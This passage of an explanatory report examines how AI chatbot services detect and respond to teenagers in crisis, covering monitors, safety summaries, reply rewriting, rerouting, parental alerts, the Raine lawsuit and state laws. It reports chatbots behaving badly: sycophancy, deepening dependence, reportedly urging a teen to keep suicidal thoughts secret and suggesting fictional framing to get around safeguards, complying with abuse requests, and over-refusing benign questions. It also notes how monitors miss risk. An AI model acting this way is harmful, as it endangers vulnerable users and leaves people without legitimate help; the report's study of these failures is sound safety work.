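Park and colleagues acknowledge that GAUGE may mistake empathy for harm. For example, "I understand why you feel hopeless" contains the kind of word that raises the score. GAUGE may also overlook slang and emojis, which teenagers use often. Mistaking harm for empathy is most worrying in conversations where the chatbot plays a devoted friend. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes chatbots that did harm through warmth, by deepening a user's dependence or making suicidal thoughts seem normal. A monitor built on emotion words could easily mistake such replies for good ones.

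### ASTRA: judging the conversation as a whole

*Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, 2026) describes ASTRA, which gives the entire conversation to GPT-5-Chat. The prompt defines eight kinds of risky behaviour, four by the user and four by an AI therapist, and the model returns yes or no for each.

Three clinicians wrote 100 test conversations of roughly 15 to 60 turns. They were asked to make about half of the risks subtle, such as a user calling life pointless. Two people rated each conversation, and a third settled their disagreements. ASTRA's accuracy was at least 0.90 in every category, but its recall (sensitivity) ranged from 0.55 to 1.00.

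Those ranges are compatible because most conversations don't contain any given risk. In the second batch of 50, the AI therapist was rude or otherwise inappropriate in 11. ASTRA missed five of them but judged the other 45 conversations correctly, so its accuracy was 90%.

ASTRA was best at detecting users' thoughts of self-harm. It found every case with no false alarms, but there were so few cases that its true recall could be as low as 84%. It was worse at detecting when the therapist had handled self-harm badly, which matters more for a service that wants to correct its own chatbot. It caught 74% of those conversations, with a plausible range of 54% to 90%.

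Some errors matter less than others, but 22 of the 100 conversations had at least one, and nine had an error about self-harm or harm to others. The second version of the prompt also covered poor replies to signs of child abuse or neglect, a risk that MindGuard's labels leave out. Still, clinicians invented all the conversations, and real teenagers may write quite differently. A service could run ASTRA after every turn, but the test used finished transcripts, so it doesn't show whether ASTRA would detect a risk at turn 10 or only at turn 50. Szoke concludes that the results don't show ASTRA is ready for real-world use.

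### Safety summaries: remembering a warning in the next chat

None of these methods tracks risk from one chat to the next. A running score, for example, restarts at zero when the user opens a new chat. OpenAI introduced its safety summaries in May 2026 to address this problem.

A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summary. OpenAI describes what triggers one only broadly, as signs of risk in rare, serious situations. For now, it limits the work to suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary and how much of the earlier conversation to consider. The summary is limited to facts and isn't meant to record the user's tastes or personalise ordinary replies. OpenAI keeps it "only for a limited time" but doesn't specify how long.

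OpenAI tested the new training and the summaries on conversations designed to be difficult. Within one long chat, safe replies improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% where the danger was to others. Across separate chats, the gains on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, were 39% and 52%. OpenAI didn't publish the rates before or after, and the same 50% gain could describe very different systems:

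| Safe replies before | Safe replies after | Unsafe replies after |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 60% | 90% | 10% |

The gain does limit how high the starting rate could have been, because a rate above two thirds would pass 100% if it rose by half. Taken literally, this means at least a third of the earlier replies in OpenAI's long self-harm test weren't safe. Seven months earlier, the company had reported over 95% reliability in long chats. The two figures are compatible because the October test covered requests for instructions, while the newer one covered risk that becomes clear only gradually. But they do show that a single reliability figure is a poor guide to long conversations in general.

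OpenAI also had the summaries themselves rated, in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average doesn't show how serious the errors were. Two thirds of the summaries could have lost one point for a small slip or, if the scale starts at 1, one in six could have been entirely wrong and the rest perfect. If a girl asks how to help a suicidal friend and the summary says that she is suicidal herself, ChatGPT might treat her next questions with suspicion that she can't explain. In ordinary chats, at least, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

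Even an accurate note puts the user's privacy at risk. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) points out that people expect privacy when they talk about suicidal thoughts, but that preventing suicide often requires sharing information. A safety summary can turn a passing remark into a separate record about a person's mental health, which a data breach or a court order could expose. On a shared family account, the chatbot could wrongly apply a note about one child's crisis to a sibling's questions. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any way for users to read a note, correct it or have it deleted along with the chat. A teenager who suspects that the chatbot is keeping notes may also say less, leaving it little to summarise.

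## Correcting the chatbot's course in mid-conversation

A filter, a running score or a safety summary can warn a service that a conversation may be going wrong, but the service still has to decide what to do about it. It can do as little as suggest a break or as much as close the chat:

| Action | What the user sees | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | A suggestion to pause | The user dismisses it and carries on |
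| Crisis-line notice | A banner or sentence with a helpline | The number is out of date, or the user won't call |
| Safe completion | An answer without the dangerous part | The model misjudges which part is dangerous |
| Added instruction | Nothing, though later replies change | The model ignores it or applies it too widely |
| Rewriting | A revised reply in place of the model's draft | Harm stays in, or useful content drops out |
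| Rerouting | A reply from another model, perhaps slower or in a different tone | The new model carries on where the old one left off |
| Blocking | A refusal or an error message | The user gets no help and asks elsewhere |
| Ending the chat | A closed conversation | The user starts a new one or stops seeking help |

Break reminders depend on how long a session has lasted, whatever the user is talking about. An unnecessary reminder does little harm. But a child who opens a chat in crisis won't see one for a long time, and a child who has spent an hour working up to a disclosure may see one just as she makes it.

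Crisis-line notices respond to what the user writes. Anthropic, which makes Claude, runs a classifier on Claude.ai that checks for signs of suicidal thoughts and for fiction about suicide or self-harm. When it flags a conversation, a banner offers a chat with a trained professional, a helpline or services in the user's country. Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude kept offering crisis support when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject. But in tests by Nepal and colleagues, which left out the app's software, the later Claude Opus 5.5 almost never repeated a referral that the user had declined. A banner helps in such cases because separate software displays it regardless of what the model writes.

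Helpline information also has to be correct. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 frequently sent people with eating disorders to an American helpline that had stopped working in 2023. The model also misstated helplines' confidentiality policies, which may be the first thing a teenager hiding a problem from her parents wants to know.

Safe completion depends on whether the model can separate the useful part of an answer from the dangerous part. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user who claimed to be updating a school's safety lessons asked how adults gain a teenager's trust in order to abuse it. Opus 4.6 listed general tactics, which was appropriate, but sometimes added sample phrases. Anthropic thought the phrases were too general to help an abuser much, but still wanted the model to handle such questions better.

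An added instruction is text that the model reads but the user doesn't see. To deal with the defunct helpline, Anthropic changed Claude.ai's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every chat, so that Claude would recommend another organisation. When its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, Anthropic again relied largely on the system prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions reports that safety instructions improved how the models handled harmful requests, both in single messages and in longer conversations.

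A company can change an instruction much faster than it can retrain a model, but the change covers only its own app. A teenager with an eating disorder could easily be using a diet app built on Opus 4.6, and that app would keep recommending the defunct helpline until its developer added a similar instruction. Anthropic urged developers in that field to add one.

Blocking, which includes stopping a reply partway, is the surest way to keep harmful text off the screen. Ending the chat also prevents the next reply. Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end conversations because the models themselves might have welfare. In its tests, Claude Opus 4 tended to end harmful conversations when it could, and Anthropic gave requests for sexual content involving minors as an example of what the model avoided. Closing the chat on someone who makes such requests is easy to defend, but a suicidal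 fifteen-year-old may have told nobody else, and closing the chat on him could confirm his belief that nobody wants to listen.

### Rewriting a bad reply

Rewriting a reply is meant to remove the harm while still giving the teenager an answer. *CR4T* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for this, called "Critique-and-Revise-for-Teenagers", which treats both unsafe replies and bare refusals as faults to repair.

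Suppose a sixteen-year-old asks how to hide his drinking from his parents. A small classifier first assigns his message to one of five domains, here substance use. The chatbot then drafts a reply, which the system checks for unsafe content and for refusal. If the draft is acceptable, it goes to the user unchanged. If the draft gives tips for hiding alcohol, or only declines to help, a language model rewrites it under the rules for that domain:

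| Domain | What the rewrite removes | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content and boundaries | Explicit descriptions, anything that makes coercion seem normal | Clear boundaries, a trusted adult where appropriate |
| Toxicity and social harm | Insults, threats and rumours | Respectful wording, ways to calm a conflict |
| Self-harm and mental health | Practical details of methods | Acknowledgement of distress, encouragement to seek support |
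| Risky and illegal behaviour | Guidance for the act | Risks, consequences and lawful alternatives |
| Substance use | Advice on getting, using or hiding substances | Health information without judgement, sources of support |

The boy would get no help with hiding alcohol, but he might learn what heavy drinking does at his age and whom he could talk to. This works only if the classifier chooses the right domain, which it did 85% of the time in An and colleagues' tests. If it files a message about self-harm under risky behaviour, the rules call for a warning about consequences even though the teenager needs someone to acknowledge her distress.

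An and colleagues tried the system on four open models with 513 prompts, nearly all from two collections of risky questions from children. They also tested a version that rewrote every reply, including the good ones.

| | Unsafe replies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 1.22% | 11.65% |
| Every reply rewritten | 0.73% | 9.11% |
| Only flagged replies rewritten | 0.39% | 3.75% |

Rewriting only the problem replies worked better than rewriting all of them. When the system rewrote every reply, refusals from Llama 3.1 rose from 17% to 25%, so rewriting must have turned some acceptable answers into refusals. Selective rewriting repaired 95 of Qwen2.5's 99 problem replies but only 31 of Llama's 91. A service would need to test the method on its own model before relying on it.

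Most of the improvement was in refusals. Only 25 of the 2,052 original replies counted as unsafe, and the count fell to 8. Both numbers are probably too low, because An and colleagues used Llama Guard to identify unsafe replies. When Park and colleagues tried a version of Llama Guard on MinorBench, one of the two collections used here, it missed nearly every case. A reply that the detector misses never gets rewritten and counts as safe in the results.

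An and colleagues also count a bare refusal as a failure on MinorBench, where refusing is the intended answer. This seems the better approach to questions about self-harm, since a rewritten reply can decline the dangerous part and still offer support, but a short refusal may be all a twelve-year-old needs when asking for pornography.

Two language models scored the 262 problem replies before and after rewriting. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average score rose from 3.65 to 4.09 for constructive guidance and from 3.54 to 3.93 for useful information. The gains were largest for self-harm and mental health, at about 0.65 points on both measures. The gains were modest, and the two models' scores agreed only loosely, but the results suggest that the rewriting did more than soften the tone.

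The tests covered single questions and involved no real teenagers. CR4T checks one reply at a time, so it would probably miss drift over a conversation. It also needs the complete draft before it can decide anything, so it delays every reply, as full buffering does. A rewrite of similar length roughly doubles the wait.

### Changing the question

*SaplingGuard* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) intervenes before the chatbot replies. The system keeps a profile of the teenager, uses it to look for risks in the conversation, and changes the message the chatbot receives if it finds one.

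The stable part of the profile includes the user's age, school level, grades, family environment, interests, personality and susceptibility to peer influence. The software updates the other part at every turn with the current topic and the user's emotional state.

The system then searches a list of 36 risk rules. Twenty-two of them concern problems that look innocent on the surface, such as academic pressure, stereotypes and unhealthy dieting, and 14 concern open dangers such as self-harm and violence. Each rule gets a score:

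score = 0.65 × match with the message + 0.35 × match with the profile

Of the five highest-scoring rules, those that score at least 0.5 go forward. Suppose a girl asks whether revising until 3 a.m. is normal, and her message matches a rule on academic pressure at 0.45, which is too low on its own. If her profile describes a top student in a demanding family and matches the rule at 0.65, the combined score is 0.52 and the rule goes forward. (The match values are invented.) In Tan and colleagues' tests, adding the profile raised the share of searches that found the right kind of risk from 50.8% to 63.7%.

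A language model then reads the whole conversation and judges whether each rule applies. Rules that apply stay on the list for later turns, so they still cover a vague follow-up such as "so should I?" If the girl then asks how to get by on four hours' sleep, the software might rewrite her message as a question about planning revision around enough sleep. It also adds a short instruction telling the chatbot what to avoid and what to offer. She still sees her own question on the screen, above an answer to a slightly different one. If the software has misread her, the answer will seem evasive and she will have no way of knowing why.

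Tan and colleagues tested the system on 276 scripted conversations of three turns, with ten teenage profiles and nine chatbot models. The system reduced the average share of harmful replies from 17.10% to 5.27%. The difference grew as the conversations went on. By the third turn, models without the system gave harmful replies 23% of the time, compared with 5% for models with it.

The researchers tested which parts mattered by removing them one at a time, using only the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 as the chatbot. Without any guard, 18.4% of its replies were harmful. A reply earned the top rating if it clearly rejected the harmful idea and gave constructive guidance.

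| Version | Harmful replies | Top-rated replies |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5.3% | 21.7% |
| No profile | 6.6% | 20.7% |
| No separate risk judgement | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| Fixed policy text instead of a changed question | 4.5% | 13.0% |

About nine tenths of the reduction in harm remained without the profile. The profile had the largest effect at the third turn, where removing it raised the share of harmful replies from 3.9% to 7.6%, so it may help more in long conversations than in these short ones. Adding fixed policy text before the user's question prevented slightly more harm than changing the question, but produced fewer very good replies.

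All 276 conversations contained a planned risk in the same seven categories that the system's rules on hidden risks cover. The results therefore don't show how often SaplingGuard would change a harmless question or how it would handle a risk that its rules leave out. Most of the chatbots were older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which probably left more room for improvement than a current model would.

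In the tests, the system received a complete starting profile, including labels such as "neglectful" for a girl's family. A real service would have to ask for this information or infer it from chats, and then protect a file on a child's home life and personality. The file would need an expiry date, limits on who can read it, and a way for the teenager to correct it.

Errors in the profile could last a long time, because SaplingGuard replaces a stable entry only when the new one has a higher confidence score. If a boy jokes that his parents wouldn't notice if he vanished, the software might record neglect with a confidence of 0.8. If he later mentions that his mother helps with his homework, and the software scores that evidence at 0.6, the neglect entry would stay. Since most of the benefit came without the profile, a service could reasonably start without one, or keep only the changing part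 and delete it when the chat ends.

### Handing the conversation to another model

Rerouting sends the user's question, unchanged, to a different model. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some sensitive chats to reasoning models like GPT-5-thinking, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and OpenAI said GPT-5-thinking applied safety guidelines more consistently.

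A false alarm does less harm with rerouting than with blocking, because the user still gets a full answer. Rerouting therefore suits uncertain cases, and a service can set a lower threshold for it. The main drawback is a longer wait or a change of manner. A teenager who has talked to the same friendly chatbot for weeks may find that it sounds unfamiliar when she tells it something serious.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported how replies had changed after it updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, with advice from more than 170 clinicians. It measured the change in three ways:

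| Subject | Fall in poor replies, real traffic | Fall in poor replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Good replies in automated tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

These figures mainly describe the updated model, and the self-harm figure for real traffic also reflects other new safeguards, so none of them isolates the effect of rerouting. Still, all three methods showed an improvement on every subject, so the replies probably did become better by OpenAI's standards.

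It is harder to say how good the replies became. OpenAI reported percentage reductions in poor replies but gave no starting rate for real traffic, so the number that remained is unknown. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable only 71–77% of the time. The automated tests therefore measure how well the model follows OpenAI's definition of a good reply, which a fair number of professionals would sometimes define differently.

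### Taking over a conversation that has already gone wrong

A model that takes over a rerouted conversation receives all of the first model's replies and continues from them as if they were its own. The tendency towards further concessions, which weakens safeguards in long chats, therefore affects the new model too. Anthropic compares correcting a conversation midway to steering a ship that is already moving.

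Anthropic tests this with a technique called prefilling. It takes real conversations about mental health, suicide or self-harm that users have shared through a feedback button, and has a newer model continue them partway through. Older Claude models wrote the earlier replies, and some of those replies were poor. In December 2025 Anthropic published the results next to those for single messages that showed a clear risk:

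| Model | Appropriate reply to a single risky message | Appropriate reply after taking over a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 91% |

On single messages the three models are almost equal, but in the takeover test they are up to 55 percentage points apart. A company that tested only opening messages would have found little reason to prefer Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.1. The next model, Opus 4.6, did best of all, though Anthropic puts its lead over Opus 4.5 within the margin of error. (Anthropic had first published 70% for Opus 4.5, a figure from an earlier version of the model, and later corrected it.)

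The results were much worse for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). In a similar test, Opus 4.5 corrected its course appropriately in 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad replies, so the sample differs in kind from the one in the self-harm test. Anthropic attributes the low scores partly to a trade-off between warmth and pushing back. Haiku's training had emphasised pushing back, and its objections could feel excessive.

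Opus 4.5 recovered very well when the subject was suicide or self-harm but poorly from flattery, which matters for teenagers because flattery is closer to the way a child becomes dependent on a chatbot. Newer models have improved. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Opus 4.7 took over conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, and it was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship advice. The same study found sycophancy in 18% of advice conversations where the user had pushed back and in 9% of the others. A correction is therefore most likely to fail when the user argues with it, as an upset teenager may well do.

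All of these conversations came from Claude.ai, which requires users to be 18 or over, and from people who chose to share them. The rates for teenagers could be quite different.

A service could make a takeover easier by removing the worst earlier replies from the text that the new model reads, or by replacing them with a short factual summary. Anthropic's tests left the old replies in, so they don't show how much this would help. Changing the history could also cause confusion, because the teenager can still scroll up and ask why the chatbot has changed its mind about something it no longer has any record of. A system such as CR4T should put its rewritten reply into the conversation history in place of the original draft, because otherwise the model would keep building on text that the software had rejected.

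### Refusal compared with repair

The argument for refusing is that a chatbot can't make things worse if it says nothing harmful. The objection is that many alarming questions have a harmless purpose, and a refusal doesn't help the person who asked.

Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, tested what happens after an unhelpful first answer. They took 398 questions that sound harmful and gave each a harmless purpose, such as a marketing student asking how people imitate a celebrity's account. For each question they listed about 18 pieces of harmless information that the user needed and counted how many of these each of 14 models supplied.

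| What the simulated user did | Share of the needed information supplied, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Asked the question with no explanation | 11–38% |
| Explained the purpose at the start | 25–72% |
| Kept asking or objecting without explaining | 15–50% |
| Explained the purpose in later messages | 37–75% |

The models withheld information they had because they misread the request. When users explained their purpose, the models supplied much of the missing information, far more than when users only objected. The multi-turn figures somewhat overstate the models' performance because they count everything supplied over several replies, but so do the figures for users who never explained.

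Longer conversations also produced more harmful content. When users explained their purpose, the worst reply's harm score rose on a 5-point scale by between 0.6 points (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 2.4 points (Qwen3-Next-80B). Zheng and colleagues found that conversations ended up about equally harmful however cautious the first reply was. A flat refusal at the start therefore did little to keep later replies safe, at least among these models.

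Every simulated user in the experiment had a harmless purpose. Some real teenagers will lie about theirs, for example by inventing a class project, and a model that accepts every explanation would be easy to deceive. The simulated users also always sent another message, whereas a real fourteen-year-old who gets a refusal may close the app, so a helpful first reply is more valuable than the experiment can show. When a child asks about self-harm, it seems better to decline the dangerous part, ask what is going on and offer support than to wait for an explanation that may never come.

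Repair can also make a chatbot too agreeable. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated users who became more emotional, blamed others and justified their own bad behaviour. The chatbots mostly stayed polite and safe, but some moralised rigidly, while others were so understanding that they stopped challenging the behaviour. Both faults became more likely as the emotions escalated. The researchers made the simulated users deliberately difficult and modelled them on ethically awkward dialogues rather than on teenagers, so the results are better evidence of how chatbots fail than of how often they do.

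Even a successful correction may not last beyond the chat. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, asked six chatbots for messages justifying digital abuse, such as secretly tracking a partner. ChatGPT 5.2 complied with 142 of 1,600 prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 54. The researchers then replied in the same session that the message was harmful and cited a European Union directive on violence against women. The models acknowledged the harm in every case.

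Lyu and colleagues then sent the same prompts again in fresh sessions:

| | Complied again the same day | Complied again seven days later |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 137 of 142 (96.5%) | 140 of 142 (98.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52 of 54 (96.3%) | 54 of 54 (100%) |

The correction changed only the text the model was reading, not its parameters, so a new session started from the same point as the first. If a teenager gets a chatbot to take back a cruel answer, it may still give that answer to the next teenager who asks, or to her in a later session.

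Putting the warning first worked much better. When Lyu and colleagues placed a short preamble about the directive before each request, all six chatbots refused nearly every request, including four that had originally refused fewer than 1% of them. A company can add such a preamble to every chat, which makes it more dependable than leaving users to object afterwards. But all the prompts in the experiment asked for harmful text, so it didn't test how many ordinary questions about a jealous boyfriend the preamble would block.

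## Human review and alerts to parents

OpenAI's human review and parental alerts are meant to let parents know in time when something is wrong. A parent who knows can sit up with a suicidal teenager or take her to a doctor, which even a chatbot that corrects itself perfectly can't do.

### From a flag to a parent's phone

If a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's writes that she doesn't want to go on living, software first has to detect the message. OpenAI lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (which recognises copies of known files) among the tools it uses to find signs of risk. It doesn't describe pausing the chat after a flag, so the teenager can presumably keep writing and getting replies from ChatGPT.

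After software flags a conversation, a member of the review team opens the case. Reviewers work in secure systems under confidentiality rules and can see only limited information about the user. They read the surrounding conversation because software can flag an alarming phrase without identifying why someone wrote it. If a student wrote the phrase for a drama class monologue, the reviewer can dismiss the flag without alerting her parents.

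OpenAI's published standard for alerting parents is short. In September 2025 it was "signs of acute distress", and it is now a serious self-harm concern. The decision to send an alert therefore depends heavily on the judgement of the reviewer on shift.

The father learns the type of concern but not what his daughter wrote, and OpenAI's support staff can't give him the transcript if he asks. This protects her privacy, but he can't tell whether she plans to harm herself that night or made a bleak remark that a reviewer took seriously. OpenAI advises parents to ask about the teenager's immediate safety, listen without judgement and help her contact a professional or someone she trusts.

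It is unclear how long the father would wait for an alert. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky, writing for the Youth AI Safety Institute, note that OpenAI has yet to disclose the delay. They also want to know how many families have linked their accounts and how often the system fails to send a needed alert. Outside tests with simulated teenagers can only partly measure how often that happens. For a similar feature for adults, OpenAI aims to finish its review in under an hour. At that speed, the alert would reach the father around midnight, when he may well be asleep.

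The size of the review team also limits how sensitive the software can be. If a million teenagers had linked accounts and one in a thousand triggered a flag on a given day (both numbers are invented), reviewers would have a thousand cases to read. At ten minutes each, that would take 167 hours, a day's work for 21 people. If OpenAI lowered the threshold and the flags doubled, it would have to hire another 21 people or let the queue grow. A longer queue would delay serious cases too, unless the software sorted cases by urgency.

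Parents may miss some alerts because of how accounts are linked. A teenager can link to only one parent at a time, so the other parent may receive no alerts. Alerts can take a few hours to start working after the accounts are linked. They stop when ChatGPT identifies the account holder as 18 or older, so a wrong age estimate can switch them off, although ChatGPT notifies the parent of the change.

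### Eating disorders and violence

The alerts that OpenAI added in 2026, for disordered eating and violence, don't work in quite the same way as those for self-harm:

| Concern | What leads to an alert | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Trained reviewers find a serious concern | Accounts must be linked |
| Disordered eating | Trained reviewers find behaviour that could signal a health problem | Ordinary chats only, not ChatGPT Work or the coding tool Codex |
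| Violence | OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over conversations about acts of violence | Not meant for fiction, gaming, news, politics or general anger |

An eating disorder usually develops over weeks or months, so a delay of some hours matters less than it does with suicide. Detection is harder, though, because one question about calories means very little and a reviewer needs to see the pattern.

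OpenAI sends parents a violence alert only after it has decided to shut the teenager's account. It said in July 2026 that it had designed these alerts to be narrow. A teenager who writes horror stories or rages about a teacher shouldn't cause one. The drawback is that parents aren't told about worrying messages that fall short of a ban. Vidhya Ramalingam, founder of the violence-prevention organisation Moonshot, which advised on the feature, argues in OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) that telling parents gives families a chance to step in early. An alert that follows a ban is not very early, but it may still come before any violence.

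When OpenAI sees an imminent and credible risk to other people, it also notifies the police. It doesn't require the user to state a target, a means and a time, because someone planning an attack may never mention all three to a chatbot.

OpenAI has been more reluctant to involve the authorities over self-harm. In August 2025, it said it did not refer such cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. A month later, OpenAI said it was working out when to contact emergency services, for example if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent. On its current help page, OpenAI tells parents to call emergency services themselves.

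### Trusted contacts for adults

Adults have had a voluntary version since May 2026. A user picks one adult, such as a friend or relative, who has a week to accept the invitation. If software later detects a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start the conversation herself. Trained staff then review the case and decide whether to send a short notice. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes these steps, which differ from parental alerts in several ways:

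| | Parental alert | Trusted contact |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | The one linked parent or guardian | An adult whom the user chose |
| Concerns covered | Self-harm, disordered eating, bans over violence | Self-harm |
| Warning to the user beforehand | None described | Yes |
| Published goal for review time | None | Under one hour |
| Chat transcript shared | No | No |

The warning lets the user contact her friend before OpenAI does, which is probably better for both of them. It also lets her remove the friend as a contact or insist that she was joking, and OpenAI might reasonably worry more about this with a fourteen-year-old. But a teenager who gets no warning learns about the alert from a parent, and may not confide in ChatGPT again.

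### Character.AI and Meta

In March 2025, Character.AI introduced a weekly email that tells parents how much time a teenager spends on the service and with which characters. The email involves no human review of crises. The company had already faced lawsuits by then. Jackson (2025), in *ChatGPT's New Parental Controls Include Notifications About Self-Harm*, mentions two, one of them over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. In November 2025, Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, which removed most of the conversations in which a teenager might disclose a crisis. But a teenager who passes as an adult can still have those conversations, and their parents won't be notified.

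Meta announced in October 2025 that parents would be able to switch off teenagers' private chats with its AI characters and see the topics their children discussed with its AI. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to the characters while it developed a new version. A list of topics can show a parent that something is changing long before a crisis. But parents also see the topics discussed by teenagers who are in no danger, such as a boy who has been asking whether he might be gay. OpenAI's alerts contain far less information, and the company sends them only when a reviewer has found a serious concern or it has closed an account.

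### The Raine case

None of OpenAI's alerts existed when Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation software had been scoring his conversations for months. By the parents' count, it flagged 377 messages for self-harm; 181 of them scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16.

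The family says OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him. They contrast this with requests for song lyrics, which ChatGPT would refuse on copyright grounds, ending the exchange.

If these figures are right, the main problem was a failure to act, since a better classifier wouldn't have helped with messages that already scored above 90%. Even a very strict threshold would have brought the boy to a reviewer's attention 23 times if reviewers had been looking for self-harm. But the human review that OpenAI described in August 2025 covered threats to other people.

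The family also alleges that the last photograph Adam uploaded, which showed preparations for his suicide, scored 0% for self-harm risk despite months of earlier messages about suicide. Detecting the risk would have required a classifier that interprets images more accurately, or one that analyzes them together with the earlier conversation.

The family cites OpenAI test results in which GPT-4o, the model behind these chats, did worse in longer dialogues. It scored 100% on self-harm instructions when each test was a single question, but 73.5% when OpenAI tested it with longer dialogues.

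The family says that OpenAI's software produced its scores in real time, but attributes the score for the last photograph to the Moderation API, OpenAI's service for developers. If some scores came from running the messages through that service after his death, they would not prove that OpenAI detected the danger at the time, only that it could have.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 court filing, the company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also argued that he broke its terms of use and repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around the safeguards, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*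 reported. The company said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family's original complaint quoted his chats selectively, and that it had given the court the full transcripts under seal.

If the figures of more than 100 referrals and 377 flags are both correct, the model and the classifier each detected the danger many times, and the only response was more text on a screen. The argument about disguise has some force, because a message can score 95% for self-harm content and still be part of a story, though the family alleges that ChatGPT itself suggested the fictional framing. Whoever suggested it, a person needs to read the conversation when software can't tell whether a message is part of a story or a real plan.

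Timing also matters for alerts. By the family's account, the last exchange took place before dawn and Adam's mother found him a few hours later, so an alert sent that night might have come too late. An alert in March, when the flags were already increasing, would have given his parents weeks to respond.

No trial has yet tested these claims. The Judicial Council of California has combined the GPT-4o lawsuits from several counties into one proceeding in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, and the court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raine case among them. In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). That October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three more suits,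 one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

### What the law requires

California and New York were the first American states to pass laws on crisis safeguards in companion chatbots. These are the main duties in California's SB 243 and New York's law as the two states enacted them in 2025:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
| Crisis protocol | Prevent suicide and self-harm content, refer users at risk to crisis services, publish the protocol | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, refer users to crisis services |
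| Reminders | For known minors, at least every three hours: take a break, and this is an AI | For all users, at the start and at least every three hours: this is not a human |
| Reporting | Yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027 | None |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

California defines a companion chatbot broadly, as one that gives human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. ChatGPT could easily fit that description. New York's narrower definition covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue on personal matters.

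California's reminders apply only when the operator knows that the user is a minor. Whether an age-prediction score counts as knowledge is an open question, but companies will find it harder to claim they didn't know as their predictions improve.

Neither law requires a company to have a person review a flagged chat or to tell a parent. California requires operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they have for dealing with suicidal thoughts. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to help more than 100 times. Under this rule, his conversations would have added more than 100 to the total, and readers would have taken that as evidence that the safeguard was working. A count of flagged users whose cases reached a person would be more useful, though companies would have to report it without identifying anyone.

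Jackson notes that children under 14 in Italy need a parent's consent to use AI systems. However, a parent who consents won't necessarily be alerted if the child has a crisis later.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate but coordinated suits that eight American state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The states allege, among other things, that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. A ruling on such a claim could matter more for alerts than either statute does, because a company that advertises alerts would have to show that they work.

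### Whether to tell a parent

The simplest argument for alerts is that a parent can do things software can't, such as staying with the child, removing dangers from the home and finding treatment. OpenAI quotes Arthur Evans, head of the American Psychological Association, on the evidence that social connection protects people in distress. Some teenagers may also want someone to find out. The Raines allege that their son wrote that he wanted his family to notice and stop him, and that ChatGPT urged him to keep it between the two of them. An alert might have led his family to notice and intervene.

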